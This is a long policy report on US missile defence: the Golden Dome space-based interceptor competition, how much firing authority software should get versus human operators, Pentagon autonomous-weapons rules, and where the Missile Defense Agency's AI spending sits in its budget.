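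Supporters of space-based interceptors assumed an easier target than they would probably have faced. In 1990, the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller allowed 600 seconds from the launch of a Soviet SS-18 to the release of its last warhead. Stein and colleagues calculate from the specifications of a space rocket based on the SS-18 that its engines burned for only about 245 to 264 seconds, and they allow another 100 seconds for the release of most of the warheads. Assuming a 30-second delay before interceptors are fired, shortening the timeline from 600 seconds to 360 roughly triples the number needed. Interceptors also could not usefully take the whole 600 seconds, because one that struck at 595 seconds would arrive after the missile had released nine of its ten warheads.

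Supporters were also optimistic about weight, expecting each interceptor to weigh 40 to 45 kg. The physicist David Wright recently estimated that a fuelled kill vehicle alone would weigh 95 kg, Stein and colleagues report. He estimates that a complete satellite able to intercept missiles in their boost phase would weigh 2,490 kg, according to defensehub, in *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*.

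The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, during its shift away from weapons in space. The Soviet Union, whose missiles the system was meant to stop, no longer existed. The hardware was also far from ready. A failed test in 1992 was meant to evaluate an interceptor with a speed of 2 km/s, a third of the speed most studies of the system assumed.

The MDA later planned a satellite called NFIRE that would fire a small projectile at an incoming warhead. The agency removed the projectile from the design after critics called it a step towards space-based interceptors, and launched the satellite in 2007 with only sensors and communications equipment.

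### The prize competition

The Space Force, not the MDA, runs the present programme. In November 2025 the Space Force began by awarding contracts of less than $9 million each to companies it did not name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Space Force Awards Secret Contracts for Golden Dome Interceptors* (2025). Space Systems Command announced that the Space Force had signed 20 agreements with 12 companies by early 2026, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. The companies include large contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and newer firms such as Anduril, SpaceX and True Anomaly.

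The companies compete for prizes at four milestones, or "gates". The first covered designs and ground tests of components, and companies had different tasks, including moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion. At the second gate, with flights starting in 2027, teams must launch an interceptor to a designated location in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Arms Control Association. Production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judges a full constellation feasible.

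On 11 August 2026, Guetlein announced that all 12 companies had passed the first gate. On 30 November, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped several of them for falling short at that same gate. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems are out of the group developing software to control the armed satellites, according to *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (2026), an account of the report in the Austrian magazine trend. Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace are out of the group developing the interceptor technology. SpaceX is still competing for the hardware.

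Both accounts could be true if every company met the minimum and officials then kept only the best. Faisal (2026) explains in *Pentagon Cuts SpaceX From Golden Dome Interceptor Group* that the Space Force compares the prototypes on cost, speed and performance. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly are among those still competing. Booz Allen had promoted its own design, Brilliant Swarms, with 2,000 satellites carrying interceptors of 40 to 80 kg. Wright judged these interceptors far too light.

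Officials have not explained whether the control software would choose targets or only manage the satellites. The second gate, as Bloomberg described it, may not show whether boost-phase defence can work. A team could pass it by sending an interceptor to a chosen point in space on a schedule known in advance, without having to detect a launch, decide within seconds to fire or hit an accelerating rocket.

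## How much the machine may decide without a person

The 180-second boost-phase example allowed 15 seconds for the decision to fire. A person could press a button in that time but could hardly investigate a doubtful launch. The Pentagon therefore has to settle which decisions need a person at the moment of firing and which to leave to software.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of detecting a target, deciding, firing and checking the result. A person's possible roles in the loop are easiest to tell apart by what happens if that person does nothing.

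| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each engagement | The weapon does not fire |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop an engagement | The weapon fires |
| Out of the loop | Cannot intervene in time | The weapon fires |

Having a person on the loop is of little use unless that person has time to judge the shot. If software announces a shot five seconds before firing, and a crew member needs ten seconds to compare the track with flight plans, the crew member has to decide whether to cancel before finishing the comparison.

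The same weapon can move between these roles. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the targets and a crew member orders each engagement. In its automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the crew stops it. Aegis has a wider range of settings, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in his book *Army of None* (2018). The crew enters rules about features such as a target's speed, height and direction. In most modes a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship, but in the mode called Auto-Special the ship fires at anything that matches the rules. The radar and missiles are the same in every mode, so whether Patriot or Aegis is an autonomous weapon depends on its setting.

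### What went wrong in 1988, 2003 and 2024

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The captain made the decision to fire, and had less than four minutes to do so. The investigators blamed the crew's misreading of the data on stress and the expectation of an attack.

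An automatic mode could have done better or worse, depending on its rules. It would have spared the airliner if the rules barred firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes, but not if they required firing at anything that approached and ignored radio warnings.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the criteria for that class were too broad, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A person approved the shot, but the Patriot crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

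Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. In Scharre's account, a false missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered a shot. The people involved did not understand clearly enough which decisions they had already handed over to the machine.

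The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in that war with nine ballistic missile attacks. Those numbers make even a small error rate dangerous. Suppose the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 4 aircraft

If there had been nine real missiles, nearly a third of the objects shown as missiles on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. The same error rate would do far less harm during a raid of 100 missiles with no aircraft nearby.

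Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly automation bias. It can make human approval worth much less than it seems:

chance of a wrong shot = chance the software is wrong × chance the person misses the error

If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the operator misses a fifth of its errors, about 0.2% of approved shots are wrong. If the operator is rushed and misses nine errors in ten, the figure is about 0.9%, close to the 1% expected with no operator. The operator will also reject some correct recommendations, which lets missiles through.

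In *Losing the Loop*, written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that people start to defer to a system that seems reliable. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and want compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation. Their model gives people a deeper role when the risk is high and machines more freedom when time is short. A nuclear missile attack meets both conditions, so the model does not settle how much freedom the software should have in the case that matters most here.

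Nobody fired at the attack drone that killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 40 at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. Gopalaswamy and Dant say it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and they treat the case as a failure to tell the two apart. More automation would not obviously have helped, because software that could not distinguish the drones would have had to fire at both or at neither. Firing at both could have been the better rule, since a mistake would have destroyed only an unmanned aircraft. People could have chosen that rule beforehand, provided the base had a weapon ready and could detect the attacker in time.

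### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon first issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not require a person to approve every shot. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

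Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software finds and ranks the candidates, times the shot and guides the missile.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or will stop or request input from an operator if it cannot.

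Some missile defences are exempt from this review. The exemption covers supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more missiles than the defence can easily handle. The weapon must be used for "local defense" and engage equipment, not people, and an operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rules on testing and human judgement. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit the exemption when they defend a base or a ship in automatic mode.

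Space-based interceptors fit the exemption for local defence of a base poorly, because a shot at a missile over North Korea would be meant to protect the whole United States. If the satellites could fire without a person's approval, they would probably need the senior review.

The Next Generation Interceptor may avoid the review for a different reason. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of aircraft, and leave the rest to a semi-autonomous weapon. If the cloud of objects from one missile counts as such a group, kill vehicles could divide the objects among themselves without making the interceptor autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

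It is less clear how the directive applies to command software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that the directive does not cover the software that allocates resources in a crisis. This second argument overstates the gap, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software that ranks targets or brings them to an operator's attention. The argument is stronger for a network that serves many weapons but is not part of any of them.

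Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days.

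The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It called for reliable, controllable AI that respects the chain of command, but did not repeat the requirement for human judgement over the use of force. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since.

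Some senators responded to the order within days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how Hegseth would address the risks if the new version cut testing or limited operators' judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force.

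### What officials and critics want for Golden Dome

Guetlein told an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026 that Golden Dome's command and control could keep people fully in the loop in peacetime. If a threat accelerated, he said, it could shift gradually towards "more and more automation".

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, goes further. She argues that command-and-control systems must make decisions without human input to defend the country against massed missiles and hypersonic salvos, because such attacks leave so little time (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Her claim is about battle management, the direction of sensors and weapons during an attack, so someone could accept it and still want a person to decide whether an attack has begun.

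Defense One reported that Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". But the software he described recommends intercepts, and if it had to wait for a person's answer, that person would still be in the loop. People would be on the loop only if the software acted on its recommendations unless someone objected. Wald also proposes cutting the number of people from a dozen to two, which would make objecting harder because each person would have more to watch. If there were 60 tracks, each person would have 30 instead of five.

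Lozano hopes AI will allow smaller crews, and said the Army will need "remotely operated, autonomous-based formations" if it has to support Golden Dome after 2027 (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025).

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept the need for automation but object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. They want to know who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the software may then begin by itself, and what it does with a track that could be a launch or debris. They point to Langley, a base in Virginia that drones flew over on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Base personnel detected the drones but could not establish their purpose. Nobody had the authority to act, and faster software would not have provided it.

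The sliding scale also has a problem with surprise attacks. Golden Dome's first stage is supposed to stop a decapitation strike, which an enemy might well launch in apparent peacetime, when the defence is slowest because a person must approve every shot. Missiles could pass the boost-phase layer before anyone had given the system more autonomy, and ground-based interceptors would have to stop them later. The Pentagon could avoid this by giving the satellites standing permission to fire at certain launches, but then a person would no longer approve every shot in peacetime.

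### The argument from speed

The case for removing people from individual firing decisions rests on four premises:

1. An attack leaves too little time for people to decide.
2. It contains too many missiles for people to approve shots one by one.
3. Software decides at least as well as people do.
4. Waiting does more harm than firing by mistake.

The boost and terminal phases of flight leave only seconds for the decision, but the midcourse phase is long enough for a person to approve a GMD launch from Alaska if the radars find the warhead early. Lack of time is therefore a good argument for automating space-based interceptors and terminal batteries, but not GMD.

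Approving each shot individually is impractical in a large attack. At ten seconds per missile, one officer would need 50 minutes to approve shots at 300 missiles. The officer could instead approve a plan for the whole raid, which an exact solver can produce in less than a second, and let the software revise it as interceptors hit or miss. The size of an attack is therefore a strong reason to automate the assignment of interceptors, but a weak one to automate the decision to start firing.

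Software is clearly better than people at the arithmetic of assigning interceptors to targets. The evidence that it is better at recognising targets is much weaker, since the MDA has published no error rates for its discrimination software and the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado began with a misclassification.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opposes machines making lethal decisions in ground combat but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. He reasons that targets are easy to distinguish in an uncluttered sky. This is too optimistic about missile defence, because the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Iranian airliner were all shot down by mistake in the sky, and decoys can make space very cluttered. A better reason to allow autonomy in space is that a mistaken shot there is unlikely to kill a bystander.

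Ramos also knows how human judgement can fail. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped. AI could likewise give a missile-defence crew reasons to doubt a track as well as recommendations to fire.

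The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to the Claude models, but their developer, Anthropic, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions. Amodei was talking about large general models, so his remark is weak evidence about a program that only sorts radar tracks. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon.

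Whether waiting does more harm than a mistaken shot depends on what the defender might hit. If p is the probability that a track is a real threat, firing is worthwhile when p times the harm prevented exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a wrong shot. Rearranging gives the confidence a defender needs:

required p = harm of a wrong shot ÷ (harm of a wrong shot + harm prevented)

Suppose a ship is tracking either a missile that would kill 30 people on board or an airliner carrying 290. If only lives count, the crew should be at least 91% sure it is a missile before firing (290 ÷ 320). If the track is either a nuclear warhead or a piece of debris, and wasting an interceptor does one-thousandth of the harm the warhead would do, a 0.1% chance that it is a warhead is enough to justify firing. That threshold would rise if interceptors were scarce, or if another nuclear power might mistake the shot for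 an attack.

The need for speed is therefore a reason to let software assign interceptors and time their launches once a person has decided that an attack is under way, especially where a mistake would only waste an interceptor. In the boost phase, the decision that an attack has begun and the decision to fire must be made within the same few seconds, so if the Pentagon automates only one of them, it must accept the delay of waiting for a person to make the other.

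### Whether rules approved in advance count as human control

If software has to fire before anyone can consider the individual shot, people can still decide beforehand when it may fire. Planners in peacetime can consult lawyers and allies, rehearse unlikely cases and change their minds. The captain of the Vincennes, who had four minutes, could do none of that. Annett and Giordano accept authority over a system's design as a form of human involvement, though they warn that no one deliberates at the moment of action.

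Approving a rule in advance gives people control only if they can predict what the rule will do. In the Tornado case, people had approved the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew followed them, but nobody had intended those criteria to cover a British jet.

Machine learning makes it harder for an officer to know what a firing rule will do. An officer can understand a rule to fire at any object that falls towards a base at more than 2 km per second. If the rule is instead to fire at anything a classifier rates as at least 50% likely to be a warhead, its effect depends on the classifier's training data and the enemy's decoys, even though it looks just as clear. If the decoys change, the rule the officer approved will select different objects.

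Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. A radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds, without human approval, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison has two weaknesses. A false warning sends people to a shelter for no reason, while a false shot uses up an interceptor or destroys something. The United States also has no comparable record of ICBM attacks from which to correct its rules, so it would have to depend on exercises and simulations.

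The Space Review's article proposes that software record what it observed, how confident it was, which options it scored, and which version of the model it used. It also calls for a named official who has the power to override the software and must answer for its decisions. The records would probably be most useful after tests, when engineers could compare the software's choices with what its commanders had meant it to do. They would be less useful for deciding whether a commander should raise the level of automation during an attack.

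For that, the Pentagon would need to specify which officer can move Guetlein's slider and on what evidence, such as detections by two different kinds of sensor. It would also need a rule for moving the slider back. Gopalaswamy and Dant worry about an enemy who has learned what moves it. They could launch a few unarmed rockets to push the system into automatic fire, then let it use up its interceptors on them.

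## What the Missile Defense Agency funds

The Missile Defense Agency asked Congress for $12.35 billion for research and development in fiscal 2027, about 50% more than it had in 2026. Part of that money pays for software that tracks missiles, looks for warheads among decoys and helps to assign interceptors. The Department of War's public list of research spending, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), divides the request into 27 lines, and none of their titles mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. The agency funds AI through larger lines for sensors, command software and research, so the public tables don't show the total spent on it.

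### Requests, appropriations, ceilings and obligations

A dollar figure for missile defence can mean several things. A request is the amount the president asks Congress for. An appropriation is the amount Congress allows the Pentagon to commit. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, made when the Pentagon signs a contract or places an order. A contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order under a contract, and actual orders can total far less.

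Take C2BMC, the agency's command network, in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. In the Missile Defense Agency's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2025), part of the detailed book that supports its request, the agency asked for $634.2 million. Congress appropriated $597.4 million in the regular defence budget. The reconciliation law of July 2025, a special budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, added $23 million:

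597.4 + 23.0 = $620.4 million

The agency did not have to commit all of that in 2026. According to the Department of War's *FY2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*, the Pentagon has until 30 September 2029 to obligate reconciliation money, and some of its plans refer to contracts in later years.

Figures can also change after Congress votes. The Pentagon may move modest sums between lines on its own authority, and the 2026 spending agreement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee sets the threshold for research money at $15 million. The 2025 figure for C2BMC rose from $551.8 million in the June 2025 book to $567.6 million in the list published ten months later.

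The gap between request and appropriation was much wider for the agency as a whole. Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency's FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025) reported that the agency requested $13.2 billion for 2026, including $10.5 billion for research. About $3 billion of the total depended on the reconciliation bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The agency's research lines ultimately received $8.25 billion.

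Congress may not have refused the difference, because some reconciliation money for the agency's projects seems to have gone through other accounts. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027* (2026) reports that Collins told a House subcommittee that reconciliation money had put the Glide Phase Interceptor back on course for delivery in 2031. Yet the agency's Hypersonic Defense line, which pays for that interceptor, contains no reconciliation money for 2026, so the agency's own budget lines probably understate the work it manages.

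The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's 2027 request relies partly on another reconciliation bill, including for Golden Dome and AI. All of the agency's $12.35 billion, however, would come from regular appropriations.

### The lines most likely to contain AI

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars from the April 2026 list. The 2025 and 2026 figures are amounts the agency could commit, and the 2027 figures are amounts it requested.

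| Research line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2BMC | 568 | 620 | 940 |
| Sensors | 227 | 189 | 865 |
| Advanced Research | 50 | 77 | 483 |
| Special Programs | 477 | 520 | 1,743 |
| All MDA research | 8,079 | 8,250 | 12,355 |

The four named budget lines account for almost two-thirds of the agency's budget increase in 2027, but much of the extra money has little to do with AI.

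The C2BMC budget line funds the network that combines tracks from different sensors and passes them to the weapons. Collins said the agency would build on this network to process more data and help commanders manage a mass raid, work that could use machine learning. He also said the network would expand to more sensors and weapons and provide "secure, physical communication links" for all new sites. The budget line does not show how much would go to software and how much to equipment.

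The Sensors line covers ground- and sea-based sensors for warning, tracking, discrimination and fire control, according to HigherGov's *Ballistic Missile Defense Sensors*, a summary on a site that compiles government contract data. The agency funds other sensors through separate lines, which in the 2027 request include $125 million for the Long Range Discrimination Radar, $274 million for the floating X-band radar and $96 million for space programmes.

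The jump in Sensors from $189 million to $865 million probably overstates the growth in what the agency wanted. HigherGov gives the 2026 request as $672.6 million, while the agency's book gives $197.6 million for regular appropriations alone. The agency probably hoped to get the other $475 million through reconciliation, but only $8 million of that appears in the line. If the agency did want the full $673 million for 2026, its 2027 request is about 29% higher.

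The Missile Defense Agency asked for $17.4 million for Advanced Research in 2016 and expected that to grow to only about $21 million by 2020, according to *Advanced Research*, a chapter from that year's book. The 2027 request is 28 times the 2016 figure. Most of the recent increase probably comes from $460 million that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agency wants for the Low-Cost Interceptor, Project Maverick and other advanced research.

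The Low-Cost Interceptor is meant to be cheap enough to build in large numbers, and a prototype test is due in 2028. Project Maverick, the planned 2027 test against a hypersonic glider, needs software to combine data from several sensors, but it also needs a glider, a rocket to launch it, and aircraft or satellites to watch it. DefenseScoop found no separate amount for Maverick in the budget request, let alone for its software. A sixfold rise in Advanced Research is therefore poor evidence of a sixfold rise in AI research.

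Special Programs is the hardest line to interpret, because the Pentagon publishes the total but classifies what it buys. It was the agency's seventh-largest research line in 2026 and would be the largest in 2027. The $1.2 billion increase is about 30% of the growth in the agency's research budget. A much smaller line, titled "Regarding Trench", has a request of $30 million. Members of Congress can examine such programmes through classified documents, but the public cannot tell whether the money is for AI, a new sensor, a weapon or something else.

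### Looking for AI in the justification books

The agency's justification book gives much more detail than the list of budget lines. For each project, one form describes the planned work, another lists the contractors and amounts, and a third gives the schedule. The cost forms are detailed enough to include a 2024 entry of $25,000 for licences for MATLAB, a commercial program for calculation and modelling.

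The entries for discrimination show how little this precision helps. In one system-engineering project, the agency planned to spend the following in 2026:

Boeing: $8.0 million
Parsons: $5.0 million
the agency's own staff: $2.6 million

That comes to about $15.6 million. The Missile Defense Agency lists each contract's type and the month it expected to start committing money, but the cost form does not identify the engineering methods used. The same entry could pay for a classifier that learns from radar data or one that follows hand-written rules. The sum covers only central engineering work, since separate lines fund individual radars and interceptors, including their software.

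Funding for battle-management software is also scattered, and some of it falls outside C2BMC. The schedule for the BMD Enabling Programs line includes the JTMC Bridge between the services' fire-control networks. The agency also planned about $29 million of work on "joint integrated command and control" under that line in 2026. The Aegis line pays for updates to Cerberus, a planning tool for air and missile defence, and the agency expected to spend less on those updates in 2026.

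A keyword search for "AI" can pick up unrelated spending and miss relevant programmes. In the book, the term matches AI Solutions, Inc., which was due to receive $7.8 million in 2026 for quality and mission assurance, the work of checking that equipment is reliable. A search of programme names would miss Advanced Object Classification, which uses machine learning.

Labelled budget lines would help only a little. The Army had three research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, which totalled $68 million in 2026 and are blank in the 2027 request. The Army can pay for the same research under other titles, so it has not necessarily given up on AI.

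Collins told Congress that the agency was building AI into its network of sensors and weapons, but he gave no dollar amounts. He also described using AI in "battlefield and boardroom processes", so some of the agency's AI spending may go on office work. The agency has a cloud-based system, ORBIT, that speeds up the paperwork for buying equipment. Software of that kind could make the agency more efficient without playing any part in decisions about missiles.

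Even someone with access to every contract would have to decide what counts as AI spending. A learned classifier needs examples, and the best ones come from flight tests. The agency wants $1.07 billion for testing and $519 million for targets in 2027. Those flights would take place even if nobody used the data to train a classifier, so counting their full cost would overstate AI spending. Leaving out the cost of collecting and labelling the data would understate it.

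The public tables are consistent with AI plausibly making up as little as 2% of the C2BMC request (about $19 million) or as much as 20% (about $188 million). The same uncertainty applies to the Next Generation Interceptor, where the software that assigns kill vehicles to targets is a small part of a $1.34 billion line that also covers rockets, kill vehicles and tests.

The books have also become less useful for following trends. The 2016 book gave planned spending for the following four years, but the 2026 book has only dashes in the columns for 2027 to 2030. In May 2026, the Missile Defense Agency's *Budget Information* page still listed the 2026 book as the newest, although reporters were quoting from 2027 budget documents that described Project Maverick.

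The agency could clarify much of this spending without revealing how any algorithm works. It could publish a total for software that uses machine learning, define what counts, and give separate figures for weapons, testing and office work. Secrecy may justify leaving out Special Programs, but it does not justify omitting these figures for every unclassified budget line.

### How companies get the money

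SHIELD is the agency's largest contracting arrangement, with a ceiling of $151 billion and more than 2,400 qualified firms. The agency uses it to place orders for missile-defence work, including work for Golden Dome. Qualifying allows a firm to compete for orders but does not guarantee it any, so a company's announcement that it has a place on the contract does not mean it has earned money from it.

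The ceiling also tells an outsider very little about future spending. It is about 12 times the agency's entire 2027 research request:

151 ÷ 12.35 = about 12.2

Congress would have to appropriate the money over many years, and the agency would have to place the orders. The ceiling works out to an average of about $63 million per firm, but the qualifying firms range from specialists in a single component to builders of whole weapon systems, and most of the money could go to a few of them.

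The agency buys early research most visibly through small-business awards. It publishes a topic, small firms propose ways to tackle it, and the agency pays some of them to try. In 2019 it awarded such a contract for applying machine learning to hypersonic custody, which means tracking a missile continuously without confusing it with another object. HigherGov's *Small Business Innovation Research* lists advanced computing and software, human-machine interfaces, hypersonics and integrated sensing among the programme's research areas.

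The agency's small-business line had $110 million in 2025, or about 1.4% of its research money. The line is blank for 2026 and 2027, as are the corresponding lines at other defence agencies. Agencies normally fill these lines during the year by setting aside a share of their other research money, and the amounts show up only afterwards, so the blanks do not mean that the agency has cancelled the programme.

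In June 2025 the Missile Defense Agency asked small firms for ideas under the topic *Low Cost Interceptors for Missile Defense* (2025). Less than a year later, it asked Congress for money for a much larger programme, the Low-Cost Interceptor. The public documents do not establish that the firms' ideas led to the programme, but the sequence shows why a small award can matter more than its value suggests.

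NOBLE, short for Nimble Options for Buying Layered Effects, is aimed at companies that do not usually work for the Pentagon. Collins called it a "multiple authority announcement", a standing invitation that lets the agency choose among several legal forms of agreement. One form the agency favours is the other transaction agreement, which is exempt from many of the rules for ordinary defence contracts. That can make it much easier for a software company without government-contract specialists to take part.

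Collins said NOBLE had been "highly successful" in attracting new suppliers, but he did not give the number or value of the awards. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether newcomers are winning major work or small experiments.

Established contractors still have a strong position. The agency gave Raytheon and Lockheed Martin contracts without competition to continue developing the Standard Missile-3 and the Aegis weapon system. This is practical because the companies that built a system know how a change in one part of its software may affect another. But it also means a new company with a better way to classify targets on Aegis ships would probably have to work with Lockheed Martin to get it into service, no matter how many firms qualify for SHIELD.

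### Handing over THAAD

Collins told Congress that the agency was "returning to a role" as the Pentagon's leader in missile-defence science and technology. It would leave mature systems to the services and concentrate on developing new ones and making the services' equipment work together.

THAAD is the largest current example. The Army already operates the batteries, but the agency has managed their development, software and much of their support. In April 2026, the agency and the Army were working out how to transfer the THAAD project office and parts of its AN/TPY-2 radar programme by the end of September.

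The transfer complicates comparisons between years. The agency had $503 million in 2026 for its two terminal-defence research lines, which include THAAD. Both lines are blank in 2027. Without them, the agency's research budget grows from $7.75 billion to $12.35 billion, an increase of 59% instead of 50%.

THAAD's total funding would rise from $1.3 billion in 2026 to $12.5 billion in the 2027 request, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Weapons*, so the blank lines do not mean the programme is being cut. The increase includes money for buying equipment. Defense Daily's *Pentagon More Than Doubles Funding For Missile Defense Interceptors In 2027 Request* reported that the agency's own procurement budget would grow from $2.5 billion to $5.7 billion, largely for Standard Missile-3 Block IIA interceptors. THAAD's 2027 total is more than twice that $5.7 billion, so most of its money must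 be in another budget, presumably the Army's.

There is a good case for the move, because supporting batteries in combat takes up the time of engineers and managers who could be developing new defences. THAAD has fired hundreds of interceptors to defend Israel, and the agency produced several urgent software updates for the batteries during the fighting. The Army has to train the crews and keep the batteries running anyway, so it makes sense for the Army to decide which repairs and upgrades come first.

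The transfer could also complicate the agency's AI work. THAAD's combat records include data on real missiles, debris and mistakes, which are valuable for training and checking a classifier. Once the Army controls the programme, the agency will need dependable access to those records and a quick way to get improved software back into the batteries. Collins promised close cooperation with the services, but the budget tables do not show who will pay for sharing the data and software.

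The agency sometimes keeps spending on a system after handing it over. It wants to raise its research spending on the Long Range Discrimination Radar, which now belongs to the Space Force, from $56 million to $125 million in 2027. The agency has also taken on more work in Ground-based Midcourse Defense, where the government has taken over from a contractor the job of making the weapon system's parts work together.

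The return to research is only partial. Advanced Research would grow from 0.6% of the agency's research budget in 2025 to 3.9% in 2027, while the lines for Ground-based Midcourse Defense and its next interceptor would together take 22%.

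## How money and authority are divided across the Pentagon

The MDA is one of several organisations that build American missile defences. For 2027 the administration requested about $18 billion for Golden Dome and $68 billion for other missile defence, according to the Arms Control Association. The MDA's research and procurement requests come to roughly a fifth of that total. Much of the rest would go to the armed services and the office of General Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome and reports to the deputy secretary of defense.

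### One engagement, several budgets

In the earlier example of a North Korean missile aimed at Boston, Space Force satellites detect the missile's exhaust, and the SDA's low-orbit satellites are meant to follow the missile after its engines stop. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the Space Force owns and the MDA upgrades, looks for the warhead. The MDA's C2BMC network passes the track to GMD, and soldiers, most of them from the Army National Guard, launch an interceptor that the MDA developed and bought. The soldiers answer to U.S. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the homeland but controls none of the budgets in the table.

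| Step | Equipment | Who pays | 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | Next-generation infrared warning satellites | Space Force | $1.4 billion |
| Follow the missile from low orbit | Tracking satellites | SDA, within the Space Force | $1.7 billion |
| Find the warhead | Long Range Discrimination Radar | MDA, for upgrades | $56 million |
| Pass the track to a weapon | C2BMC | MDA | $620 million |
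| Destroy the warhead | Homeland-defence interceptors | MDA | $1.5 billion |

The satellite and interceptor amounts come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*. These amounts pay for both future equipment and equipment that would be used today.

Each step depends on money that another organisation controls. If the Space Force's tracking satellites arrive two years late, the MDA could finish its battle-management software on time and still lack the tracks it needs to engage a glider.

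The Navy pays for Aegis ships and their crews, while the MDA develops and buys the Standard Missile-3 that the ships fire at ballistic missiles. The Army runs the Patriot and THAAD batteries and pays for IBCS, its fire-control network. The Space Force runs the competition to build space-based interceptors. Guetlein's office is developing the command-and-control network that should connect all these systems.

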